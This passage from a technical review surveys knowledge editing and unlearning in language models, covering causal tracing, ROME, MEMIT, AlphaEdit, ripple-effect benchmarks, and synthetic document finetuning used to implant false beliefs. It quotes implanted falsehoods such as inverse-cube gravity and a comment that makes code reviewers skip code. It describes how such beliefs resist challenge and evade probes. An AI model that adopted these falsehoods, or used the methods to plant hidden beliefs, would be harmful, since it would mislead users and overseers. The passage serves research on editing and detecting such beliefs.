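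Editing many facts at once requires changes to the method. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which finds a key and a new value for each fact, solves for all the changes together, and spreads them over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new value to be exact, while MEMIT accepts small errors to fit many facts at once. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the intended answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the rewordings. After 10,000 ROME edits applied one after another, it did so for only 21.0% and 19.6%.

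*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that both methods do growing damage to neighbouring facts in GPT-J when edits are made one after another. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), tries to prevent this damage. It estimates which combinations of numbers almost never occur in the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and lets the edit respond only to those. Such unused combinations are called the null space of the keys. The two-number example has no null space because its keys vary in every direction, so AlphaEdit could not make that edit. A real key has thousands of numbers, which leaves more room, but few combinations are completely unused. AlphaEdit treats combinations whose use falls below a small cutoff as unused, so the protection is approximate.

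After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old for 98.9% of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The score for neighbours still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reported nearly the same figures. It also found that AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven in newer model families, and that its performance got worse after about 5,000 edits.

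### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits carried over to new wordings best when they targeted the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. The tracing effects peaked close to the same place. But both peaks were averages over many facts, so their closeness doesn't show that tracing can find where to edit a particular fact.

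In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time. They measured success mainly by the rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

Edits generally didn't work better at layers where the fact had a stronger tracing effect, so tracing did little to show where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, meaning edits did slightly worse where the tracing effect was stronger. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. Many facts also had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. The choice of layer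 explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores across all the edits, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, and when nearly every edit succeeds, there is almost no variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% mostly reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. The errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the rewrite scores, close to the 0.31 that would result if eight layers scored 98% and one scored zero.

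Their other checks are more informative because they left more variation to explain. The table shows how much of the variance the choice of layer explained, with and without tracing.

| Measure and editing method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score, ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Rewrite score, fine-tuning one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Rewordings, ROME | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Neighbouring facts, ROME | 1.1% | 1.5% |
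| Fact forcing, fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

For rewordings, the choice of layer left 72% of the variance unexplained, and tracing explained only about a thirtieth of the remainder. Even this small contribution may not help in choosing a layer, because explained variance doesn't show whether stronger tracing effects go with better or worse edits. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the edited prompt, rewordings and neighbours, they found that at most layers, edits did somewhat worse where tracing effects were stronger. The ceiling on rewrite scores weakens the main result as evidence, but the other measures support the same conclusion.

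Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, or when they located facts by setting hidden states to zero instead of restoring them. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. This is evidence against the explanation that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit will hit part of them.

Fact forcing was designed to make editing as similar to tracing as possible. The researchers added noise to the subject, as in a corrupted run, and edited the model to give the true answer anyway. This has little practical use, but it showed the study's clearest positive relationship between tracing and editing success. Tracing explained up to 3.2 percentage points more of the variance than the choice of layer alone. For the more practical task of erasing a fact with ROME, tracing explained almost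 nothing beyond the choice of layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a strong addition at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In one example, Benz and colleagues applied the logit lens, which converts a hidden state directly into words, to GPT-2 XL as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". Before editing, the first hint of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. The edited answer apparently took a different route through the model from the original answer, although this was only one fact.

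Causal tracing still has some use. It drew attention to MLPs and to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better at that token than at others. But it doesn't identify which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Later tests of localization

Tests on larger and newer models have not shown tracing to be useful for choosing a layer either. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts with R-ROME in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They tried every layer for every fact, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The single layer usually did almost as well. The table shows the accuracy of the edited answers on WikiBio, a set of biographical facts, where the gaps were largest.

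| Choice of layer on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Best single layer | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The first two rows have an advantage because the researchers chose those layers using the test results. But Datta and colleagues also found that a good layer for one set of facts usually worked well for another. They then developed a way to find a good layer without making any edits. Their method estimates how each layer links the old answer to the new one, using gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would affect a prediction. This led to better layer choices than causal tracing did. The method still uses a model's internals to guide an edit, but it measures how a layer would respond to a change instead of where a fact appears.

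Causal tracing may also be too unstable to give one location per fact. When Benz and colleagues traced a fact about the Space Needle, the effect peaked at layer 18 for the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three wordings of a fact about the Eiffel Tower gave peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. The researchers tried only a few prompts, but if a fact were stored in one place, rewording the prompt should not move the peak.

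A successful edit also doesn't prove that the location was right. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) returned to inference-time intervention, the method that used probes to choose attention heads and pushed their outputs toward truth. When they repeated it in Alpaca, the 16 heads with the best probes worked much better than random sets of 16. They then replaced the fixed push with one trained to make answers more truthful while keeping them informative. With this stronger method, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training all 1,024 heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and tested individually, five worked this well, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

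The probes had therefore found good places for a weak intervention, but the choice of place mattered much less when the intervention was stronger. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so a single fact might behave differently. But the result fits ROME's success at almost every layer of GPT-J, and it means this success is poor evidence of where GPT-J stores its facts.

### Choosing layers where a fact becomes readable

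The best evidence that localization can help comes from a different method of finding where a fact is stored. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing tends to find the components that turn a fact into an answer. Editing those components could change the answer to one kind of question while leaving the fact available for others. The researchers instead looked for the layers that first add the fact to the hidden state.

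Guo and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to predict which sport an athlete plays, using 1,567 athletes from basketball, baseball and football. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. The researchers then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers, which they call the fact-lookup layers, to change the sport the model associates with some of the athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned weights chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen weights, all the MLPs, or the whole model.

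All the methods worked about equally well on the kind of prompt used in training, but they differed on a multiple-choice quiz. When Guo and colleagues edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a new sport, the models edited at the fact-lookup layers chose that sport much more often than the other models did. In another task, they trained a model to forget that basketball players play basketball. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport.

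| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

The fact-lookup layers gave the best result, but training the whole model, which requires no localization, came fairly close. Most of the fact-lookup layers' advantage over causal tracing is due to causal tracing's poor performance.

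Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts would return. After changing individual athletes' sports in the models, they retrained the models on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the lost facts after edits to the fact-lookup layers, and up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. Edits to the whole model, all the MLPs or random weights again gave results that Guo and colleagues call competitive with those from editing the fact-lookup layers.

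This was also the only task on which relearning distinguished the methods. When the researchers had changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining on half of the players restored the original answers for the other half, whichever weights had been edited, because the model could learn one rule for all of them. On CounterFact, at most 7% of the old answers returned with any method. The 20% and 63% are therefore good evidence against causal tracing on one set of sports facts, but weak evidence that editing the fact-lookup layers works better than editing without localization.

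Probes gave similar results. Guo and colleagues trained new probes on the unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones. After edits chosen by causal tracing, probes in the early layers still detected the old sport for almost every athlete. After edits to the fact-lookup layers, the probes detected the old sport least often and the new one earliest.

Part of this difference arises because changing a late layer cannot alter the hidden states of earlier layers on the same prompt. In Gemma-7B, most of the MLPs identified by causal tracing were in late layers, so probes of early layers were bound to find much of the old information. The result still confirms that the information remains available for other uses, which may be why the old sport came back in the quiz. However, training the whole model or random MLPs did about as well on the probe test in Gemma-2-9B.

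The CounterFact results extend the evidence beyond sports, but they add no evidence for probes, because the dataset's answers are too varied for a simple classifier. Guo and colleagues instead chose layers by finding the components that act directly on the final answer, then the MLPs that supply those components with information. Edits to these MLPs carried over to multiple-choice questions better than edits anywhere else, including random MLPs. This is the study's strongest support for the weak claim that reading makes writing easier, because the comparison with random MLPs controls for the possibility that any set of MLPs would work equally well.

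Guo and colleagues present their findings as qualifying Hase and colleagues' conclusion, and the two studies are compatible. Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts the best layer for editing a fact, and they mainly measured success on the edited prompt. Guo and colleagues also found causal tracing unhelpful, but they located a processing stage that many facts share and tested whether edits carried over to other formats.

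### When the location is known

No one can check these methods against the true location of an ordinary fact, because finding that location requires another localization method. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deciding where to put the facts. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which made up most of the model. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights.

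The researchers then tried to remove some of the details with existing unlearning methods. Judging by the models' answers, the methods had worked, but they had mostly failed to target the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers gave a simple training method the true location, it removed the details thoroughly, and the removal withstood those attacks. Accurately locating a fact would therefore help remove it, if someone could do so. But the researchers knew this location from their own records, not from reading the model, and pretraining does not confine ordinary facts to a fixed set of weights.

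Whether localization helps may also depend on the kind of knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that most reports of localization beating random choice concern factual knowledge, which depends mainly on MLPs. It argues that the relevant MLPs change little during further training, while the attention heads behind skills such as continuing a repeated pattern do change. A map of those heads can therefore become outdated before the training that relies on it finishes.

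*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the location of the target knowledge from its entanglement, which is how much structure it shares with knowledge the model should keep. Entanglement is also useful to read, and ROME's formula allows a simple version of this. Before editing a fact about the Space Needle, someone could compute the detector's response to the keys of Pike Place Market and other Seattle landmarks to see how much of the push each would receive at that layer. Later layers might strengthen or weaken the effect, so the edited model would still need testing.

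For a single edit with ROME or a similar method, the evidence favours using a layer that has worked for other facts in the same model over choosing one by tracing the fact being edited. For fine-tuning, the MLPs that first add the fact to the hidden state are the most promising place to start, especially if the change has to hold in formats the training did not include. Training the whole model is an easy comparison to run, and it did about as well on some of Guo and colleagues' tests.

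## Making a change reach related beliefs

Someone who edits a model to place the Space Needle in London usually wants related answers to change too. A travel assistant, for example, would need to quote ticket prices in pounds instead of dollars. Edits that target the place where a model recalls a fact rarely spread this far by themselves. Training on generated documents spreads a change much further, and it doesn't require knowing where the model stores the fact.

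### What should follow from a changed fact

The edit should clearly change the tower's country, time zone and ticket currency, and a list of London's landmarks should now include the tower. Its height should stay the same.

Other consequences are open. Consider four statements:

- The Space Needle is in London.
- Its builders put it up on the site of the 1962 World's Fair.
- The 1962 World's Fair took place in Seattle.
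- The Space Needle has never moved.

These statements can't all be true. Anyone who accepts the first has to give up at least one of the others, but logic alone doesn't determine which. A news report about a tower being moved across the Atlantic would be evidence against the last statement, while a corrected encyclopedia might be evidence against the second. An edit comes with no such source, which is why Hase and colleagues argue that the right revision is often undetermined. An edited model could be consistent and still fail a test whose designers expected a different revision.

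The same problem arises in much simpler cases. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) discuss an edit that makes two people siblings. Siblings normally share a father, so one person's father has to change. If one family adopted the other person, the adopted person gets a new father. Either person could be the adopted one, so there are two valid revisions, only one of which can be right.

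### Scores on RippleEdits

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests consequences that its designers considered clear. It has six criteria, illustrated here with the Space Needle.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Change facts that follow from the meaning of the relation, such as listing the tower among London's landmarks |
| Compositionality I | Combine the new answer with what it knows about that answer, and so name the tower's country as the United Kingdom |
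| Compositionality II | Give the new answer when the question describes the subject indirectly, as "the tower with the flying-saucer top" |
| Subject aliasing | Give the new answer when the question uses another name for the tower |
| Relation specificity | Keep other facts about the tower, such as its height |
| Forgetfulness | Keep the other correct answers when an edit adds one to a list, such as a new sibling |

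Dong and colleagues edited one fact at a time in Llama-3-8B, testing each edit before undoing it. The table compares MEMIT, which edits MLPs in layers chosen with the help of causal tracing, with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same fact. Higher scores are better in every row, and the two kinds of composition share a score.

| Test | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 99.8% | 100.0% |
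| Logical generalization | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| Compositionality | 34.3% | 41.7% |
| Subject aliasing | 75.7% | 99.0% |
| Relation specificity | 38.0% | 45.6% |
| Forgetfulness | 31.2% | 28.1% |

MEMIT and LoRA almost always changed the targeted fact but usually failed to change what followed from it. MEMIT uses knowledge of where the model recalls facts, but this gave it no clear advantage over LoRA. In a smaller Qwen model, MEMIT did slightly better on logical generalization (22.1% against 17.6%) and preserved more of the facts that should not have changed, while LoRA did better on composition and aliases.

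Some of these failures may come from what the model believed before the edit rather than from the editing method. To name the city where a graduate of a university studied, a model has to know which city the university is in. RippleEdits takes that intermediate fact from an outside database, so a model that already believed the university was in another city fails even if it reasons correctly from the edit. Dong and colleagues therefore built three versions of the benchmark. One drops questions that depend on facts the model doesn't have, another replaces those facts with the model's own version, and the third supplies the missing facts in the prompt.

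ChainEdit is a method for making edits spread to related facts. It searches Wikidata for rules such as "a person's mother is usually their father's spouse" and asks the language model which rules hold generally. When an edit gives Alice a new father, ChainEdit asks the model who the new father's spouse is, then edits Alice's mother to match. This raised the logical generalization score of MEMIT, an existing editing method, from 18.6% to 58.7%. Its compositionality score rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%, and success on the edited fact itself fell to 90.0%, because MEMIT works poorly when it makes several simultaneous edits to the same subject. The gain is useful, but the original edit still didn't spread by itself. ChainEdit worked out some of the consequences and added them as separate edits, using rules mined for the same relations that the benchmark tests.

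This makes scores from different papers hard to compare. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave every method the related facts to edit as well. Under those conditions, AlphaEdit, the method that confines edits to little-used combinations of numbers, scored 60.5% on logical generalization, and MEMIT scored 58.3%. Comparing AlphaEdit's 60.5% with MEMIT's 18.6% from another paper would therefore greatly overstate AlphaEdit's advantage.

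### Predicting which neighbours an edit will damage

Besides failing to change related facts, an edit can make a model wrong about facts that should have stayed the same. Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J and found that, on average, 65% of these facts went from right to wrong.

ROME's arithmetic implies that an edit affects other keys to the extent that they resemble the edited one, so facts with similar keys should be most at risk. Huang and colleagues found that, in practice, edits did more damage when the keys of the facts to be kept were close to the edited key, and when those keys were close to one another. Closeness was less useful for predicting whether related facts would change as intended. They changed most reliably when their keys were moderately close to the edited one, and very close keys could interfere with each other if the facts needed different new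 answers. These are correlations, but a researcher can compute how close the keys are before editing anything.

Huang and colleagues' method uses such readings to plan the edit. It chooses new values for the main fact and its consequences together, and penalizes large changes to any fact whose key resembles one that should stay the same. In Llama-3-8B it scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. The method refused 3.7% of edits because they looked likely to fail. The scores count these refusals, since leaving them out would have inflated the results.

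It is less clear how much the readings contributed. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty on large changes, relation specificity fell by 16.3 points. But removing the penalty eliminated the limit on the size of every change, as well as the part of the penalty that depends on the keys. A fairer test would have kept the limit and made it the same for all facts.

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, provide better evidence that reading keys can limit damage. They reasoned that each subject's key contains a part shared by most subjects, perhaps because it marks the subject as a proper noun, and that an edit tied to this part will affect all of those subjects. They computed the keys of 10,000 subjects, found the directions that these keys share most strongly, and removed those directions from the key before editing. They also restricted the new value to two directions, one that promotes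 the new answer and one that suppresses the old. Either step alone gave a better balance of successful edits and undamaged facts than AlphaEdit. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, the two steps together preserved 74.2% of neighbouring facts, compared with AlphaEdit's 31.0%, and changed slightly more of the target facts. This supports the weak form of the claim, because reading how the model represents subjects in general made edits safer, though it didn't locate any particular fact.

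### Scoring what the model writes

AlphaEdit's 31.0% is much lower than the 67.9% its developers reported for neighbouring facts in the same model after twice as many edits. The two tests used different selections of facts, but the scoring probably explains much of the gap. The developers only compared the probability of the true answer with that of the edit's new answer. The SUIT study required the model to produce the true answer, and used only facts that it had produced correctly before editing. A model that has started to write something else can therefore pass the developers' test but not the SUIT test.

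Stricter scoring also shows the damage from repeated editing. When researchers in the same study made the 1,000 edits one at a time, AlphaEdit still changed 96.5% of the target facts but preserved only 16.5% of neighbouring facts. MEMIT scored zero on every measure, including whether the edits worked. On another set of questions, the researchers checked whether answers unrelated to the edits stayed exactly the same. After AlphaEdit's edits, the first token matched in 31.2% of cases and the first four tokens in only 18.3%.

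An edit can also work under the exact conditions it was optimized for but fail under slightly different ones, and tests with short answers can miss this. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, point out that most answers in standard tests are a single token long. With Llama's tokenizer, this includes 20,534 of the 20,877 answers in CounterFact. They studied masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, starting with the tokens the model is most confident about. Edits worked well for one-token answers but increasingly badly for longer ones. The editor had optimized each edit for a completely blank answer, so the edit stopped working once the model had filled in some of the blanks. Including partly filled answers in the optimization restored most of the performance. The decline was much milder in ordinary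 language models, because the editor already optimizes each token of the new answer given the tokens before it.

### Training on documents

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated documents that treat a claim as true. The effort goes into preparing the documents rather than choosing which weights to edit.

1. Describe the world. A few paragraphs state the claim along with its background, the reasons for believing it and some of its implications.
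2. Generate the documents. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then thinks of specific ideas for each type and writes them out.
3. Revise them. The language model criticizes each document and rewrites it to be clearer and more consistent with the description.
4. Dilute them. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
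5. Train. The model learns to predict the next token in 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 web pages, using LoRA. It isn't trained to produce the tag.

The description in the first step settles many of the questions that a one-line edit leaves open. For the Space Needle, it could say that the owners took the tower apart in 2019 and rebuilt it beside the Thames, so the World's Fair would still have taken place in Seattle. One claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, and their description could specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

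The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the new claim in unrelated conversations. Without them, it learns that almost any text is likely to be about the claim. The tag lets it learn instead that such text follows the tag, so it can absorb the claim without mentioning it everywhere.

The documents average about 500 tokens each and total about 20 million tokens per claim. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with the model that Slocum and colleagues mostly used and $16 with a cheaper one. The method doesn't require finding where the model being changed stores the old belief.

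### How deep the implanted beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit by implanting 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims varied in how strongly they conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its "Liberation Day" tariffs within days |
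| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The most recent events are a weak test, because nothing in the training data contradicts them and the model often favored the false version anyway. For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one for each claim. For AlphaEdit, the researchers broke each description into single-sentence facts and edited all of them into the model.

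Three sets of tests measured how far a claim spread: downstream tasks, questions about causal implications, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from plausible assumptions. One of the egregious claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. For this claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, and the questions included some about safety rules in commercial kitchens. The estimates included a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each response fit the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

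With both prompting and SDF, the claims carried over to all three kinds of test, though the egregious ones carried over less well to the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF's success on the downstream tasks is impressive because requests to write code or use tools look nothing like the training documents. The claims also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Some of this spread may be less remarkable than it seems, because the descriptions included implications of each claim, so the 40,000 documents could have stated some of the consequences being tested.

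A response can also be consistent with a claim that had no effect on its answer. One of the subtle falsehoods was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. Asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, the prompted model cited this invented effect and estimated $23 million, while the AlphaEdit model ignored it and estimated $23.4 million. The SDF model estimated $66 million. For these estimates, the judge was told to assess whether a response treated specific false details as real, not whether those details changed the final number.

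The next tests challenged the models' beliefs. In one, the models were told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. The SDF model usually kept its false belief, while the prompted model often dropped it. For example, 59% of Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, but the SDF model still said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The other two models gave the true result. The SDF model also mostly kept its beliefs when asked to find the errors in a text that asserted them, and in a four-turn debate with a model that argued against them.

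The debates may have been a weaker test than they sound. In the Kansas example, the opposing model's argument was that such a narrow vote could hardly have had such sweeping effects, and it left out the fact that voters had rejected the amendment. Real evidence had more influence. Belief in the implanted claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. False search results changed the original model's answers about as much, so this drop doesn't show that SDF beliefs are unusually weak. It is still a serious limitation for anyone hoping to deploy an SDF model as an agent with web access.

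Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. It changed its position in at most 10% of attempts. The researchers suspect that training for reasoning doesn't yet teach models to question what they firmly believe, but that later training might. Models with up to 72 billion parameters believed claims implanted by SDF at least as strongly as smaller ones did.

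### Belief or performance

A model that answers as if a false claim were true might only be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues tested this by instructing the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but scored lower when it was also told to examine its own reasoning. In situations where a false answer would cause real harm, it abandoned subtle falsehoods and false events dated before its training cutoff far more readily than the SDF model did.

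The researchers also deliberately trained a model to play a role, using conversations that began with an instruction to pretend. When they removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the claims at all. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role instead of what it treats as true. This makes it unlikely that ordinary SDF only teaches a model to play a role.

Yet SDF seems to change beliefs mainly through repetition in varied contexts rather than by persuasion. In another experiment, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the model could tell from the notice that the documents were false, but training on them still implanted the claims about as well as training without the notice, except for the egregious ones. Attributing the claims to famous institutions instead of invented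 ones made no difference, though a rational reader would give weight to both the notice and the source.

The variety of the training documents mattered most for spreading a change to related beliefs. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they came from. The least varied set, made up entirely of paraphrases of the original description, was enough for direct questions, but more varied documents did much better on downstream tasks and indirect consequences. This fits Dong and colleagues' experiment, where LoRA training covered a single fact and the change spread poorly. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a change will spread, and much depends on the training text.

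### Why AlphaEdit did so badly

AlphaEdit is made for facts with a short subject and a short answer, and the descriptions contained few of those. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a statement that the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52% to 48%. If the edit's subject is only "the amendment", nothing connects it to Kansas or abortion. If the subject is the whole phrase, the hidden state at its end also represents all the earlier words, so the key fits that phrase and may not match when a user words the question differently. Making 50 separate edits also doesn't connect the statements into a story, as a person could.

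Using more computing power to edit several versions of each statement didn't consistently improve the results. So the much larger amount of text that SDF learns from doesn't fully explain why the edits failed.

The comparison still isn't a clean test of whether locating a belief helps to change it, because SDF and AlphaEdit also differ in their data, how many weights they change and how they change them. Slocum and colleagues may also have tested an unusual version of AlphaEdit. They describe updating the first matrix of a single MLP, while AlphaEdit normally changes the second matrix, in several layers, though this may be a slip in the description. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same documents, updating the whole model in one copy and only the layers that first add the fact to the hidden state in the other. The study does show that a change can spread widely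 without anyone knowing where the old belief was.

### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

SDF worked worst on the egregious claims. The model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, so the correct law was evidently still available. When Slocum and colleagues showed models full descriptions of the true and the false world and asked which was more likely, neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief in the egregious claims.

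Egregious claims also needed more data than plausible ones. Models came to believe plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and repeating a small set worked about as well as generating a large one. One egregious claim was that a certain comment makes code reviewers skip the code below it. Belief in this claim, measured with open-ended questions, was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents but 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead.

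Before training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. Across the 24 claims, that probability explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of SDF's success. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a worse predictor. The multiple-choice measure helps with planning a change, but it requires only the model's outputs, not access to hidden states.

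### Probes as a check

In this study, Slocum and colleagues first implanted beliefs in the model, then used a linear probe to read them. They trained the probe on 200 true and false statements about which category something belonged to, such as whether a certain airline was a company or a plant, and applied it to each implanted claim and the fact it replaced. They counted a belief as implanted if the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

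By this standard, both SDF and prompting succeeded for most claims other than the egregious ones. But the prompted beliefs were the ones the model gave up under pressure, so a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model will drop it as soon as a user questions it. The probe may have detected what the current context supports instead of a settled belief. Adding the instruction to be sceptical lowered the probe's readings more for prompted claims than for SDF ones, so a reading taken under challenge is a better check than one taken in a neutral context.

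In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any direction could separate the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The implanted true claims were a good control because they stopped the probe from succeeding just by recognizing material from the synthetic documents.

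The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the events dated after the training data ends and three of the five dated before then. Slocum and colleagues call these claims linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, which is a little too strong. The test shows that a direction learned from other topics didn't distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge, but another direction might.

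The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve what a probe can distinguish, either. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see which features contributed to such a probe. Some concerned false statements and hypothetical scenarios, as one would expect if the model had doubts, but others concerned whether something was normal or conventional. The generated documents used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than web pages do, so the probe may partly have learned the documents' style.

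Reading hidden states also revealed a side effect of SDF. Slocum and colleagues trained a small Qwen model without the tag and web pages, then compared its hidden states on ordinary web text before and after SDF. The average difference, decoded into words, included many terms related to the implanted claim, even though the text had nothing to do with it. Adding web pages to the training reduced this effect while preserving the belief. Slocum and colleagues describe SDF as a partial success. They measured how far each false claim spread and how often it intruded, but not how many neighbouring true facts the model retained, which is what the preservation criteria in RippleEdits measure.

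## Removing knowledge and checking what remains inside

Sometimes a developer wants a model to know nothing about a subject, such as a person's private details or ways to make a virus more dangerous. Removing a fact is harder to check than replacing it, because there is no new answer to look for and a model that doesn't give the old answer may still have it.

### Three meanings of "removed"

Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Success could mean any of three things.

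1. The model does not say it. None of the tester's prompts produces "Seattle".
2. The hidden states do not show it. When the model reads about the tower, no probe or other decoder finds "Seattle" in its hidden states.
3. The weights do not contain it. Nobody could work out the city from the weights by any method.

Removing a fact from the weights also removes it from the hidden states and the answers, because the model computes both from the weights. But a fact can be missing from the answers and still show in the hidden states, or be missing from the hidden states and still be in the weights. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress it. It adds that, according to a growing body of research, many methods that aim to remove knowledge also only suppress it.

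In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger define removal from the weights exactly. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) began in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Imagine that it had been 1949, that the training text said so, and that a developer trained a model on this text and then applied the same unlearning method. If the method fully removes the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from the weights in the real case. In symbols,

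I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the weights after training, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. The definition only suits answers that are practically impossible to guess. The age of the WHO doesn't fit, for example, because anyone can rule out a million years.

Suppose a coin toss had decided between 1948 and 1949, so that the answer is worth one bit of information. Someone who can name the year from the weights 90% of the time has shown that the weights contain at least 0.53 bits about it. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has shown the same, because reversing every guess would make them right 90% of the time. So if a model avoids "1948" so strongly that it always prefers "1949", the answer can still be recovered from it. With good controls, a successful reading can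 show that knowledge remains. A reading that does no better than chance shows very little, and can't show that the knowledge is gone, because another way of reading the weights might succeed.

### Training a model to forget

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model on two sets of text. The forget text contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain text represents what the model should keep. Gradient difference uses the ordinary prediction loss on both sets but reverses its sign for the forget text:

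loss = −(prediction loss on forget text) + α × (prediction loss on retain text)

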